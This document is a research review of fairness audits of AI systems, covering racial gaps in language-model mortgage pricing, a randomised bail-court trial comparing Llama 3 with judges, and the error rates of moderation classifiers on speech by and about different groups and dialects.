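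### Why only one of the papers found a gap

The two papers used mostly different models, but both tested Llama 3.1 8B. In Tripathy and Buckmann's test, it approved applicants with Black and white names equally often. In Cook and Kazinnik's, it charged Black applicants 59 basis points more with the short prompt and 5 more with the full application. The choice of model therefore can't fully explain the papers' different results.

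The way a prompt signals race probably affects the size of the gap a good deal. Tripathy and Buckmann used only names, while Cook and Kazinnik's larger gaps mostly come from prompts that stated race. With the full application, all five models had smaller gaps when the prompt gave a university instead of stating race. Bowen and colleagues likewise found that GPT-4 Turbo had much smaller gaps with names than with stated race.

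Nguyen and Tan's work suggests that a model may represent race implied by a name differently from race stated outright. They found a set of directions in Gemma 2B that captured race as suggested by names, and averaging these out across applicants cut the model's racial bias in university admissions by 57%. In prompts that stated race, this worked about as well as averaging out all the activations at that layer, so there was no evidence that any effect came from the name-based directions in particular. When the researchers reformatted the applicant's profile as a bulleted list, averaging out the same directions made the model reject nearly everyone.

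The two mortgage papers also tested different decisions. Tripathy and Buckmann asked models only whether to approve the loan, while Cook and Kazinnik's main results are about its price. A model can favor one group in approvals and the other in pricing. With the short prompt, Mistral was more confident about approving Black applicants with poor credit than their white counterparts, yet it offered Black applicants higher rates. Equal approvals in Gemma therefore do not rule out unequal prices.

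Mistral charged Black applicants 14 basis points more on the full application when Cook and Kazinnik told it that it was a white loan officer, and 7 basis points more when they told it that it was a Black loan officer.

### What a changed decision proves

Steering shows that Gemma could refuse white applicants because of a race signal if that signal were greatly amplified. Steering at 40 times the natural difference added a change about 40% as large as the activations themselves. No name on an application would change them that much. Changing the name is the realistic test, and it hardly altered Gemma's decisions.

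Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, studied a related problem by copying activations from one run of a model into another. Copying only a part chosen by training often changed the answer more than copying everything. They conclude that a successful change shows what a direction can make a network do, while copying everything shows what the network itself does. This distinction applies to the mortgage papers, but the figures do not, because Tanyel and Ayvaz did not test steering. Such effects can arise when a change activates a normally dormant part of a network, as *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) also warns that unnatural activations can set off computations that never occur with ordinary inputs.

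Removing a race signal from a model is better evidence that the model discriminates in ordinary use than adding one. If a model already charges Black applicants more, and the gap shrinks when researchers remove the signal, the model was probably relying on race. Cook and Kazinnik's correction partly meets this standard. Karvonen and Marks have a stronger case, because they derived their directions from names in invented scenarios and then used them to reduce a gap on real résumés where college affiliation was the only clue to race.

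The hidden signal could still matter if the prompt or the model changes. Tripathy and Buckmann found that prompts designed to provoke bias, or a little retraining, could make Gemma favour white names. The open models in Karvonen and Marks's test, including Gemma-3-12B, treated candidates almost equally in simple hiring prompts but favoured Black candidates when the prompt described a real company. In the mortgage test, however, steering Gemma-3-12B towards Black had produced refusals, so the effect of steering a model in one task may be a poor predictor of which group it will favour in another.

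Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require AI vendors to show that adding such directions does not systematically change decisions. The rule would have to limit how strongly the directions are added, since a large enough addition could disrupt almost any model.

### Who can run these tests

Reading or changing activations requires the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its calculations. Anyone with a suitable computer can download an open model's weights, and Nguyen and Tan's two small models each fitted on a single graphics processor. The developers of GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash keep the weights private, so Karvonen and Marks could test those models only by prompting them and examining their answers.

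A bank that runs an open model on its own computers can do this work itself, while a bank that rents a closed model depends on the developer to do it or to give an auditor access. A rejected applicant is in a worse position than either bank because, even if the model is open, the applicant would need to know which version and prompt the bank used.

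## A randomised trial in a bail court

The best evidence on how a language model would do in a real bail court comes from Ben-Michael and colleagues, who tried Llama 3 on cases that judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, had already decided. The cases came from a trial of a risk score called the Public Safety Assessment. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, judges received the score in a randomly chosen half of first hearings after arrest. The trial tested whether the score helped judges choose between cash bail and a signature bond, which is a promise to appear that requires no deposit.

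The published analysis covers the first arrests of 1,891 people, of whom 40% were white men, 39% non-white men, 13% white women and 8% non-white women. It measures how many defendants missed court (18%), were arrested again (25%) and were arrested again for a violent crime (5%).

### How often the judges and the score disagreed

A computer calculated the score in every case, including those where the judge did not see it, so Ben-Michael and colleagues could compare the score with the judge's decision in both halves of the trial.

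| | Score recommended signature bond | Score recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| Judge without the score chose signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
| Judge without the score chose cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| Judge with the score chose signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| Judge with the score chose cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges who did not see the score went against its recommendation in 30% of cases, compared with about 25% for judges who saw it. The difference is too large to be explained by chance. Even so, judges set cash bail for 25% of defendants when they did not see the score and 26% when they did. The score changed who got cash bail more than how many people got it. If the county had always followed the score, 36% of defendants would have faced cash bail.

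### What randomising the advice reveals

A false positive here is cash bail for someone who would have stayed out of trouble on a signature bond. Because of selective labels, nobody can count these errors in either half of the trial, but the difference between the halves can be calculated.

Suppose each half has 100 defendants and the judges release 75 of them. Without the score, 55 of the released defendants stay out of trouble and 20 have a new arrest. With the score, the figures are 58 and 17. Let N be the number who would have stayed out of trouble if the judges had released all 100. N is unknown, but it should be about the same in both halves because chance decided which half each defendant went into. Judges without the score set needless cash bail for N − 55 people, and judges with the score for N − 58. The score therefore prevented three needless bails, whatever N is. It also reduced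 mistaken releases from 20 to 17, so it cut total errors by six.

The calculation assumes that the score affects defendants only through the judge's decision. But a defendant who heard that a computer had rated him dangerous might behave differently as a result. Some defendants may have learned their scores, because prosecutors and defence lawyers also received them (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024, *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*). Any such effect seems unlikely to have changed the results much.

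In the real data, the score did not significantly change the judges' errors on any of the three outcomes, overall or within any group defined by race or sex. These data are interim and cover only about 40% of the trial's cases. An earlier analysis, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), found signs that the score made judges more lenient towards women and stricter towards men it rated as risky, with no substantial effect on racial differences.

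Griffin and colleagues' summary of the final report, which covers the whole trial, also found little effect. Among defendants with a score of 5 out of 6 for new crime, 45% got a signature bond when the judge saw the score, compared with 58% when the judge did not. But 28% of defendants had a new criminal case or arrest with the score and 27% without it, and days in jail and measures of racial fairness did not change significantly. Before this result was available, the county had announced in a memo by Clark-Bernhardt (2019), *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance*, that judges would get the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020.

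Griffin and colleagues suggest two explanations. The score may have been poor at telling risky defendants from safe ones in Dane County, where people with low and high scores missed court at surprisingly similar rates. Bail itself may also have had little effect, since they estimate that it changed the behaviour of only about 5% of defendants. In *Man and Machine*, Dyevre (2026) reviews research on risk scores and likewise concludes that they have so far had at most modest effects on pretrial and sentencing decisions.

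The 5% estimate also complicates what counts as a correct decision. Ben-Michael and colleagues treat cash bail as correct if the defendant would have missed court or had a new arrest on a signature bond, even if cash bail would not have prevented it. In *Triage Score*, Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026) propose measures that also depend on what the defendant would do under cash bail. These measures distinguish people whom cash bail would stop from offending from those who would offend either way and those who would offend only under cash bail. They require the stronger assumption that the researchers know everything relevant that influenced the judge.

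### Why an algorithm acting alone can only be bounded

No defendant in Dane County had bail set by an algorithm alone. Researchers can work out what an algorithm would have recommended in each old case. But where the judge set cash bail and the algorithm would not have, they do not know what would have happened had the judge followed that recommendation.

Take an invented group of 100 defendants, of whom the judge releases 75. The algorithm agrees with the judge about 70 of the 100, and these cases cannot make one better than the other. It would set cash bail for 20 people whom the judge released. The records show that 14 of them stayed out of trouble and 6 had a new arrest, so the algorithm would add 14 needless bails and avoid 6 mistaken releases. It would also release 10 people for whom the judge set cash bail, and how they would have behaved is unknown. The two extreme possibilities give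 the bounds:

| Change if the algorithm replaced the judge | All 10 would have stayed out of trouble | All 10 would have had a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Needless cash bail | 14 − 10 = +4 | +14 |
| Mistaken releases | −6 | 10 − 6 = +4 |
| Total errors | −2 | +18 |

In either case, the algorithm would set needless cash bail more often than the judge. But it might make slightly fewer errors in total or many more, and the records are not enough to tell which.

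D'Amour gives a formula for the width of this range when there is one group of judges. If w is the harm of a needless bail relative to a mistaken release, the width is (1 + w) times the share of cases in which the judge set bail and the algorithm would release. In the example, w is 1 and the share is 10%, so the width is 20 percentage points. For the real score and the judges who did not see it, the share is 9.4% and the width is about 19 points. The other half of the trial narrows the range because judges who saw the score released 89% of the people it recommended for release, compared with 85% for judges who did not, which reveals more of the missing outcomes.

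The formula also means that harsh algorithms are the easiest to check. An algorithm that set cash bail for every defendant would leave no unknown cases, because it would never release anyone the judge had not released.

In Dane County, using the score alone would have led to substantially more needless cash bail than the judges set, on all three outcomes. The number of mistaken releases did not clearly differ. Which is better overall therefore depends on w, how bad a needless bail is relative to a mistaken release. The judges were clearly better if a needless bail is at least 1.63 times as bad as a missed court date, 1.78 times as bad as a new arrest, or 0.35 times as bad as a new violent arrest. Below those values, the trial did not show which was better, and the score was not clearly better at any value from 0.01 to 100.

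Some people would set w lower. In the published estimates mentioned in connection with COMPAS, missing a re-offender is at least 2.6 times as serious as a false alarm, which makes w at most 0.38. Someone who accepts those estimates cannot conclude from this trial that judges beat the score on missed court dates or new arrests in general.

### Llama 3 in the judge's place

This method needs only a recommendation for each old case, so researchers can test any algorithm on the data, including ones the county never used. Ben-Michael and colleagues gave Llama 3 the inputs of the Public Safety Assessment, which leave out race and sex, and had it choose between release and cash bail.

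Llama 3 would have set substantially more needless cash bail than the judges, whether the outcome measured was missed court dates, new arrests or new violent arrests. This held for white, non-white, male and female defendants. Its mistaken releases generally did not differ significantly from the judges'.

Llama 3 does worse than the judges on needless bail even at the lower end of the range, so no assumption about the unseen outcomes could reverse this result. It is harder to say how far the result applies to other models and courts.

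The judges had more information than Llama 3, including a police officer's statement about the arrest and anything a defence lawyer could tell them about the defendant's family or job. Llama 3 saw only the inputs to a formula, and none of the text that a language model might use better than a formula can. The researchers also report only one prompt, which did not state how often released defendants in Dane County get into trouble. A model that overestimates that rate will set too much cash bail, and a different prompt might correct this.

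The result of the comparison depends on the judges as well as the model. Imai and colleagues describe a sister trial in Utah with 9,855 cases, where judges made the first decision from documents alone, without a hearing. Utah judges who did not have the score released only 18% of defendants without cash bail, while judges in Dane County, Wisconsin, released 75%. In 53% of the cases that Utah judges decided without the score, they set cash bail although the recommendation based on the score would have been release. The two places use the same scores, but each converts them into recommendations by its own rules. A tool that is harsher than the Dane County judges could therefore be more lenient than the Utah judges.

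Utah would also allow a fairer comparison between a language model and judges, because the researchers have the papers that the judges read, including the officers' statements. So far they have used Llama 3 only to turn those statements into numbers for a statistical adjustment, not to decide cases.

Llama 3 dates from 2024 and is far behind current models. It is still the only language model in the final version of the paper, which appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in September 2025. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) reuses the trial's data, but to simulate other ways of running such an experiment. The data and the software for calculating the bounds are public, so testing a current model would take little work. That test would still not show how a language model's advice affects a judge's decisions, though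 advising a judge is a more likely use than deciding alone.

### Errors and racial gaps among human judges

We can learn little about fairness from a comparison with judges unless we know how well and how fairly the judges decide. Judges in New York left much room for improvement. The 2018 study by Kleinberg and others used cases from 2008 to 2013 and found that a statistical model could greatly reduce jailing without more crime. According to Posner and Saran, the model had the same information as the judges and predicted the risk of flight significantly better. The 2018 study dealt with selective labels by comparing judges who differed in leniency but received similar cases more or less by chance. This method is weaker than a deliberate random draw because it relies on cases really being similar across judges.

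That success is consistent with Llama 3's failure, because the New York model was trained on past New York cases to predict one event, whereas Llama 3 was not fitted to outcomes in Dane County.

Ashesh Rambachan, an economist at MIT, searched 758,027 pretrial decisions in New York City for mistakes, meaning decisions that no consistent weighing of the harms could explain if the judge had predicted the risks correctly. Jailing many people did not count as a mistake by itself, because a strict judge may worry more about missed court dates than a lenient one does. At least 20% of judges made systematic mistakes, according to Courthouse News. Rambachan also found that replacing judges with an algorithm could improve or worsen outcomes, depending on the policymaker's goals.

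The evidence on race comes from *A Bayesian Model of Cash Bail Decisions* (2021). Williams and Kolter collected 89,751 court records from the Pennsylvania counties that contain Philadelphia and Pittsburgh and studied the 50 busiest magistrates. Nearly all were more willing to set cash bail for a Black defendant than for a white defendant with the same chance of missing court.

A simple comparison of how often each group got cash bail had suggested more equal treatment. Williams and Kolter use an invented example to show why such comparisons mislead. A judge sets cash bail for 55% of one group and 35% of another. Among those who get it, the average chance of missing court is 31% in the first group and 34% in the second. This looks like bias against the first group, and it may be, but a judge who applies one cut-off to everybody could produce the same four figures if the risks are spread differently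 within the two groups. Bias would show in how the judge treats people close to the cut-off, which the averages don't measure. Statisticians call this the problem of infra-marginality.

Williams and Kolter therefore estimated each magistrate's cut-off for each race. They assumed that magistrates set cash bail when the expected harm from a missed court date exceeds the expected harm from bail, and they estimated each defendant's risk from the recorded facts of the case. The result depends on these simplifying assumptions. If magistrates also weighed the danger of a new crime, or knew something that the records omit, this could appear in the estimates as a difference in how they treat the races. Still, a pattern this consistent across 50 magistrates is a good reason not to treat human decisions as a neutral standard.

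### Worse than the judge and less fair than the judge

Llama 3 did worse than the Dane County judges in every group, but it was not necessarily less fair. Suppose that, among defendants who would stay out of trouble, a judge sets cash bail for 10% of white people and 20% of non-white people. A model that sets it for 40% of both groups is much worse for both but removes the racial gap. If the model instead sets it for 4% and 16%, both groups are better off than under the judge, but the gap grows from 10 to 12 points.

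Determining whether Llama 3 was less fair requires comparing the extra harm it did to each group. Ben-Michael and colleagues compared Llama 3 with the judges within each group, but did not report a test of whether needless bail increased more for one race than for the other. Their results for the score are similar. On new arrests, the score acting alone set significantly more needless cash bail than the judges for non-white defendants, but the difference was not significant for white defendants. This suggests a racial disparity but does not prove one, because a difference can be significant in one group and not in the other even when the two are nearly the same size.

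Comparing groups is even harder when the model's effects are known only within bounds. If a model adds between 10 and 20 needless bails per 100 white defendants and between 12 and 25 per 100 non-white defendants, it is certainly worse for both groups, but the change in the racial gap could be anywhere from a decrease of 8 per 100 to an increase of 15.

The published measure also differs from the false positive rate, which equalized odds requires. It divides needless bails by all defendants in a group, while the false positive rate divides them by only those who would have stayed out of trouble. Selective labels hide the number of those defendants as well, so the false positive rate can also only be bounded, even for the judges. The trial's broad "non-white" category could conceal differences between Black, Hispanic and other defendants, and with only 154 non-white women in the data, even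 a large disparity affecting them might not be statistically significant.

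## Error rates of moderation systems on speech by and about different groups

Researchers audit a moderation system by running it on posts that people have labelled as acceptable or abusive. They then compare its false positives (acceptable posts flagged for removal) and false negatives (abusive posts left up) between groups.

The audited systems work in different ways. Perspective, from Google's Jigsaw unit, is a classifier trained on labelled comments for one task, scoring how toxic a text is. OpenAI's Moderation endpoint returns scores for fixed categories such as hate and harassment. A general language model such as Claude or GPT-4o can do the same job if a platform puts its rules in the prompt. Meta's Llama Guard is a language model with extra training in flagging unsafe text. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, report that platforms are turning to language models as Google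 retires Perspective, so the older audits increasingly describe systems that platforms are replacing.

### Comments that mention a group

Many audits use Civil Comments, a dataset of 1.8 million comments from online forums. Borkan, Dixon and colleagues introduced it in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (2019). Paid raters judged how toxic each comment was, and for 450,000 comments they also recorded which genders, religions, races, sexual orientations or disabilities each one mentioned. Hall and colleagues later tested their remedy for unfair decisions on the same data.

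The dataset's identity labels record whom a comment is about, not who wrote it. A Muslim's account of Friday prayers and a non-Muslim's complaint about the mosque both count as comments about Muslims. The dataset can therefore show whether a system removes harmless discussion of a group, but not whether it removes that group's own posts more often than other people's.

The raters called 8% of all comments toxic, but 14% of those mentioning women, 21% of those mentioning transgender people and 28% of those mentioning gay people. A classifier trained on comments like these can learn to treat the word "gay" itself as a sign of abuse. An early version of Perspective had this fault. Borkan and colleagues tested it on simple sentences that were either obviously toxic or obviously harmless. When they compared harmless sentences containing the word "homosexual" with toxic ones about other groups,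 Perspective gave the toxic sentence the higher score only 43% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance. After its makers added harmless training examples that used such words, the figure rose to 91%. Performance on real comments improved much less, except on short ones, which most of the added examples resembled.

Achara and Chhabra (2025), in *Watching the AI Watchdogs*, tested four commercial classifiers, from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Google Cloud and Clarifai, on comments from this dataset that mention only one group. They also collected 1,147 political comments from Reddit and labelled them left-leaning or right-leaning. All four classifiers treated comments about different sexual orientations most unequally, and OpenAI's had the widest gaps.

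Achara and Chhabra mainly measured demographic parity, which even a perfect classifier would fail here because the share of toxic comments differs between groups. However, the gaps for sexual orientation were also the largest when they compared comments that portrayed the groups in a similarly positive or negative way, so differences in the share of toxic comments may not fully explain them. Google's classifier scored as the fairest, but perhaps only because it flagged the largest share of comments. Some of its 16 categories have little to do with safety.

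### Different grounds for flagging different groups

A larger audit, *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (Proebsting, Anigboro and colleagues, 2025), compared false positives directly. The researchers tested five services: Perspective, Google's and OpenAI's moderation tools, Llama Guard, and Claude with a moderation prompt that Anthropic suggests to its customers. They used about 544,000 user comments and similar short texts, and about 24,000 longer texts, most of them plot summaries of films and television episodes. They counted a summary as acceptable if the film or episode was rated suitable for 13- or 14-year-olds.

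Researchers compared moderation errors across nine groups by dividing the false positive rate on text about each group by the rate on all text. OpenAI's tool wrongly flagged short texts about non-Christian religions at 2.19 times its overall rate. Perspective and Google's tool give scores instead of verdicts, so for them the researchers compared typical scores for harmless text. Perspective did best across the short and long texts together. Its highest ratio was for short texts about LGBT people, which typically scored 1.58 times as high as short texts in general. The highest ratio for Google's tool was 1.20 on short texts and 3.58 on longer ones. Jigsaw, which develops Perspective, had worked for years on reducing these disparities, which suggests that other companies could also reduce them.

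The researchers also estimated how much mentioning each group changes the odds of a wrongful flag in texts of the same length and source. For the three services that give a yes-or-no verdict, the table converts these estimates into multipliers, where 2 means the mention doubles the odds and 1 means it makes no difference.

| Group the text is about | Claude with a moderation prompt | Llama Guard | OpenAI's moderation tool |
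|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 1.3 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| Women | 1.9 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| White people | 1.8 | 3.3 | 1.6 |
| Non-white people | 1.2 | 2.4 | 1.4 |
| Christians | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1.2 |
| Non-Christian religions | 3.8 | 5.4 | 3.1 |
| Straight people | 0.6 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| LGBT people | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.7 |
| Disabled people | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

All three services were far more likely to wrongly flag text about non-Christian religions than text about Christians. For race, the odds rose more for text about white people, so the results don't show a simple bias against minorities. This is possibly because people tend to mention whiteness when they are arguing about race. The researchers read 50 wrongly flagged short texts from each service, and 42 of OpenAI's and 35 of Claude's were about politics. Some of the texts were biased against a group even though the dataset labeled them acceptable, so not every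 "wrongful" flag was clearly a mistake.

Services tended to wrongly flag text about disability as self-harm, text about sexual orientation as sexual content, and text about non-Christian religions as hate. Making a hate filter more lenient would therefore do little for a disabled user whose posts keep triggering the self-harm filter. Proebsting and colleagues connect these errors to stereotypes and to which words appear together in training text. If "Muslim" often appears near accounts of hatred and violence, a model may treat the word as evidence of them.

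The pattern was different for the longer texts, where Claude wrongly flagged about 25% of those about men, compared with 8% overall. Violent content may explain this. The researchers read 50 of the texts Claude wrongly flagged, and 32 described violence, typically the shootings and fights of an ordinary action film.

### One post, seven verdicts

*Model-Dependent Moderation* (Fasching and Lelkes, 2025) tested whether moderation systems agree with one another, using 958,500 hateful sentences built from templates. Each sentence began with "all" or "some", named one of 125 groups and continued with one of 55 hateful phrases, usually followed by a call to act against the group. Every group appeared with the same phrases, so any difference in a system's average score between two groups came from the group's name.

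Seven systems classified the sentences: three dedicated moderation tools, from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and four general language models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3 and Mistral Large). The prompt for the general models did not define hate speech, so their results reflect what each model classes as hate speech rather than a platform's rules.

The average score for hateful sentences about "woke people" ranged from 0.42 with OpenAI's tool to 0.94 with Mistral's. For those about Christians, it ranged from 0.59 with Perspective to 0.97 with Mistral's. Part of this variation comes from differences in scale, because the same score can mean different things in different tools. OpenAI's tool appeared to flag sentences that scored above 0.40, and Mistral's those above 0.629.

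The general models had no fixed cut-off for hate speech. Mistral Large, for example, classified a sentence about Christians as hate speech at a score of about 0.4, but a sentence about Asians only at about 0.5. An auditor who looked only at the scores would miss this difference.

Some gaps between groups are fair. Insults about race or sexual orientation scored higher than insults about education or hobbies, and many platforms deliberately give race and sexual orientation more protection. The disagreement between tools over harmless sentences is harder to defend. Fasching and Lelkes also wrote sentences that praised each group. Mistral's tool gave a score above 0.99 to praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan, while OpenAI's gave it 0.03. Platforms could reasonably differ over whether to remove such praise, but here the decision would depend on the supplier, and a platform that changed supplier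 could change whom it protects without changing its rules.

The systems also disagreed about praise that contained a slur, such as a sentence that called everyone in a group "great people" but used a slur to name the group. When the slur was racial, Claude usually scored such sentences between 0.86 and 1.0, and OpenAI's tool scored them between 0.02 and 0.14. Either could be right, because the answer depends on who is speaking and the sentence does not include that information.

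### Removing a group's posts and leaving up abuse of it

A moderation system can miss hate speech about a group and also wrongly flag harmless posts about that group. For *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) sent about five million queries to commercial tools from OpenAI, Jigsaw, Microsoft, Google and Amazon. All of them missed hate speech that avoids slurs and obvious keywords, especially when it was about LGBT people. They also wrongly flagged harmless content about LGBT, Black, Jewish and Muslim people, as well as replies that argued against hate speech. OpenAI's and Amazon's tools did slightly better than the others.

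Hartmann and colleagues found that the tools often relied on words that name a group, such as "black", to predict hate. This can give harmless posts that name the group too high a score and abusive posts that only hint at it too low a score. The second error might happen with one sentence the paper quotes, which ties a person's worth to the melanin in their skin. Moving the cut-off cannot fix both problems, because lowering it catches more coded abuse but also removes more of the harmless posts.

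Reclaimed slurs, which members of a group use among themselves with pride or affection, are the clearest case. Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, collected tweets by people who list non-binary pronouns in their profiles. They turned the tweets into 109 templates and filled each with different slurs about LGBT people. Six transgender or non-binary raters judged the posts twice, first supposing that the author belonged to the group the slur names and then that the author did not. The raters considered 15.5% of the posts harmful if the author was a member of the group and 82.4% if not.

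The researchers tested Perspective, another toxicity classifier called Detoxify, and three language models. With a basic prompt, GPT-3.5 caught 97% of the harmful posts by group members, but only 18% of the members' posts it flagged were harmful. The identity that Chouldechova applied to COMPAS implies that it flagged roughly four fifths of the members' harmless posts. When the same posts were by outsiders, GPT-3.5 missed about a third of the harmful ones, and the two classifiers missed more than half. A platform using these systems would have removed many harmless posts by members about themselves and left up much of the abuse aimed at them.

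Telling the language models that a member of the group had written the post helped little. Worked examples with explanations helped more, but even then at most 40% of the members' posts that a model flagged were harmful. All the systems did worse on posts that made the author's membership clear, for example by saying "us". These error rates are probably higher than they would be for ordinary posts, because Dorn and colleagues chose tweets that Detoxify had rated as highly toxic.

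In a November 2026 follow-up, Chance and Chang tested a wider range of language models on 300 posts containing the n-word, the f-word or the b-word. At least five members of the relevant community had rated each post, and about 59% of the posts used the slur in a reclaimed way. They paired four moderation systems (OpenAI's tool, Llama Guard 3, Google's ShieldGemma and the Allen Institute's WildGuard) with four related general models, including GPT-4o.

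None of the systems agreed reliably with the community raters. Their agreement scores ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Nearly every score for the n-word was below zero, so Black users would probably have the most posts wrongly removed. WildGuard flagged every reclaimed use of all three slurs, though its makers designed it mainly to check chatbot conversations, not social media posts. Neither the general models nor the specialised ones were consistently better.

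A moderation model may not follow its written policy. Llama Guard 3's policy defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people because of traits such as race. On an ordinary reading, this excludes friendly uses of reclaimed slurs, but the model often flagged such posts as hate, especially those containing the n-word or the f-word.

The researchers then rewrote the prompts to explain the difference between reclaimed and abusive use. This improved results for GPT-4o, Google's Gemma 2, OpenAI's tool and ShieldGemma, but worsened them for two other general models. Once ShieldGemma's policy explicitly allowed reclaimed language, the model's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 13 percentage points for reclaimed uses and 6 for abusive ones. Chance and Chang conclude that the model simply became more lenient. The larger drop for reclaimed uses suggests that the model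 could distinguish the two to some extent, but the new wording would still have let more abuse through.

The test was hard because the raters had to assume that the author belonged to the group, and a platform often does not know whether that is true. Most of the models were also well over a year old, and a current model with a detailed policy might do better.

### Dialects

A post's dialect can reveal something about its author even when the post mentions no group. Research on older classifiers found that this led to unequal removal. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*, a 2026 review, describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets as offensive if they were in African American English or were written by people who identified themselves as African American. The result for self-identified authors makes this some of the most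 direct evidence on speech by a group. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias that year in classifiers trained on five different sets of tweets.

Language models seem to have the same problem. *Operational Evidence Gaps for LLMs in Fraud Detection and Trust-and-Safety Workflows* (2026) cites an audit in which several models rated the same sentences as more toxic in African American English than in standard American English. However, a post with a higher toxicity rating may still fall below the platform's cut-off for removal.

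Faisal, Rahman and Anastasopoulos (2024), in *Dialectal Toxicity Detection*, asked three small language models to rate the toxicity of statements in 60 language varieties, including dialects of Arabic, Finnish and English. The researchers produced most of the versions with translation software or grammatical rules. The models scored 96% on average for consistency between dialects and the standard language, but their ratings matched those of human raters only 49% of the time.

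The consistency score compares a model's accuracy in the standard language with its accuracy in the dialect, without checking whether the same statement gets the same rating in both. Suppose a model rates half the statements correctly in each, but rates the rest too mildly in the standard language and too harshly in the dialect. It would score 100% for consistency even though it treated dialect speakers much more severely. The 96% score therefore doesn't rule out bias against dialect speakers.

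*DIA-HARM* (Lucas, Murtagh and colleagues, 2026) measured the two kinds of error separately for 50 English dialects and 16 detection systems. The systems were tested on false news and health claims, not hate speech, so the results apply to other moderation only by analogy. The study used grammatical rules to rewrite claims in each dialect, which keeps the meaning nearly constant but misses much of how people talk.

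Who was harmed depended on how the developers had trained the system. Systems trained only on standard English tended to miss false claims by human writers, more often in 33 of the 50 dialects than in standard English. After training on dialect examples, they tended instead to flag true claims, more often in 43 dialects. Training on both dialect and standard English examples raised that count to 50, though one older system accounted for much of the average increase. Six general language models with no training for the task also flagged true claims more often in every dialect tested. These models had at most 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may perform better.

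When a change of dialect caused an error, the system wrongly flagged a true claim 6.5 times as often as it missed a false one. In 81% of those wrongful flags, the system's confidence was above 95%. A platform that sends only uncertain cases to human moderators would therefore miss most of them.

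## Why the fairness of moderation decisions is hard to establish

No later event shows whether a post deserved removal, so every error rate in a moderation audit depends on somebody's opinion. Two careful audits of the same decisions can therefore reach opposite conclusions about fairness.

### Who decides which posts are toxic

In a hypothetical example, a group of users writes 1,000 posts and a platform removes 200 of them. Raters from outside the group call 180 of the 1,000 posts toxic, while raters from the group call only 60 toxic. The platform's removals include every post that either set of raters calls toxic.

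| | Labels from outside raters | Labels from the group's own raters |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable posts | 820 | 940 |
| Acceptable posts that the platform removed | 20 | 140 |
| False positive rate | 20/820 = 2.4% | 140/940 = 14.9% |
| Share of removals that were right | 180/200 = 90% | 60/200 = 30% |

Suppose the false positive rate for everyone else's posts is 5% whichever raters supply the labels. The platform is then more lenient towards this group than towards others when judged by the outside raters' labels, but three times as harsh when judged by the group's own labels.

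Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, measured how well raters' identities and beliefs predict how offensive and how racist they find a post. They asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, some prejudiced against Black people, some in African American English and some containing swear words. The raters also answered questions about seven attitudes, including their views on race, free speech and the harm of hate speech.

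Raters with more racist beliefs tended to give the anti-Black posts lower scores for racism. The correlation was −0.57, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. More conservative raters also tended to give lower scores (−0.44), while raters who believed more strongly that hate speech is harmful tended to give higher ones (+0.53). The raters' race mattered less. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 out of 5 for offensiveness and white raters 3.59, and their scores for racism did not differ significantly. A platform that hires raters of several races may therefore still get labels that reflect one set of beliefs.

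Conservative raters, and those with more racist beliefs, also rated the posts in African American English as more toxic than other raters did. If an audit used their labels, a system that removed too many of these posts and too few anti-Black ones would look accurate. This could happen with Perspective, whose scores for anti-Black posts were closer to the ratings of people with more racist beliefs than to those of other raters.

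Sap and colleagues found similar links in a second experiment with 173 raters and 571 posts, though fewer were statistically significant. In both experiments they asked raters for their opinions without defining toxicity. A written rule would probably narrow the disagreement, but they cite earlier work in which raters who had a definition of hate speech still disagreed widely.

Datasets usually hide such disagreement by taking a majority vote. *Jury Learning* (Gordon, Patel and colleagues, 2022) reports that one toxicity classifier scored 0.95 against majority labels, which makes the problem look nearly solved, but 0.73 once the labels of raters outside the majority also counted. The score is the chance that the classifier ranks a toxic comment above a harmless one, so guessing scores 0.5.

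### Authors, targets and readers

Auditors also have to decide which people to compare, because a post's author, anyone it mentions and its readers can belong to three different groups.

Researchers do not always measure the group they are worried about. Achara and Chhabra wanted to test whether moderation classifiers are unfair to content from users in minority groups, but most of the comments they used came from Civil Comments, a dataset whose labels record only which groups a comment mentions, so a gay man's comment about football would not be labeled as mentioning gay people.

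Moderation figures seldom account for the people who read the posts. A count of missed posts, for example, gives the same weight to a slur seen by ten people as to one seen by a million.

Platforms rarely know an author's race or religion, so researchers guess from dialect, profile text or the accounts a person follows. Mistaken guesses usually make a gap look smaller. Suppose two groups are equally large, a platform removes 10% of one group's posts and 5% of the other's, and a tool assigns 80% of each group's posts to the right group. The measured rates would be 9% and 6%, so the gap would shrink from five points to three. The mistakes may also not be random. A tool that identifies Black authors by African American English will miss Black authors who write in standard English, and the platform may treat their posts quite differently.

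### Breaking a rule and causing harm

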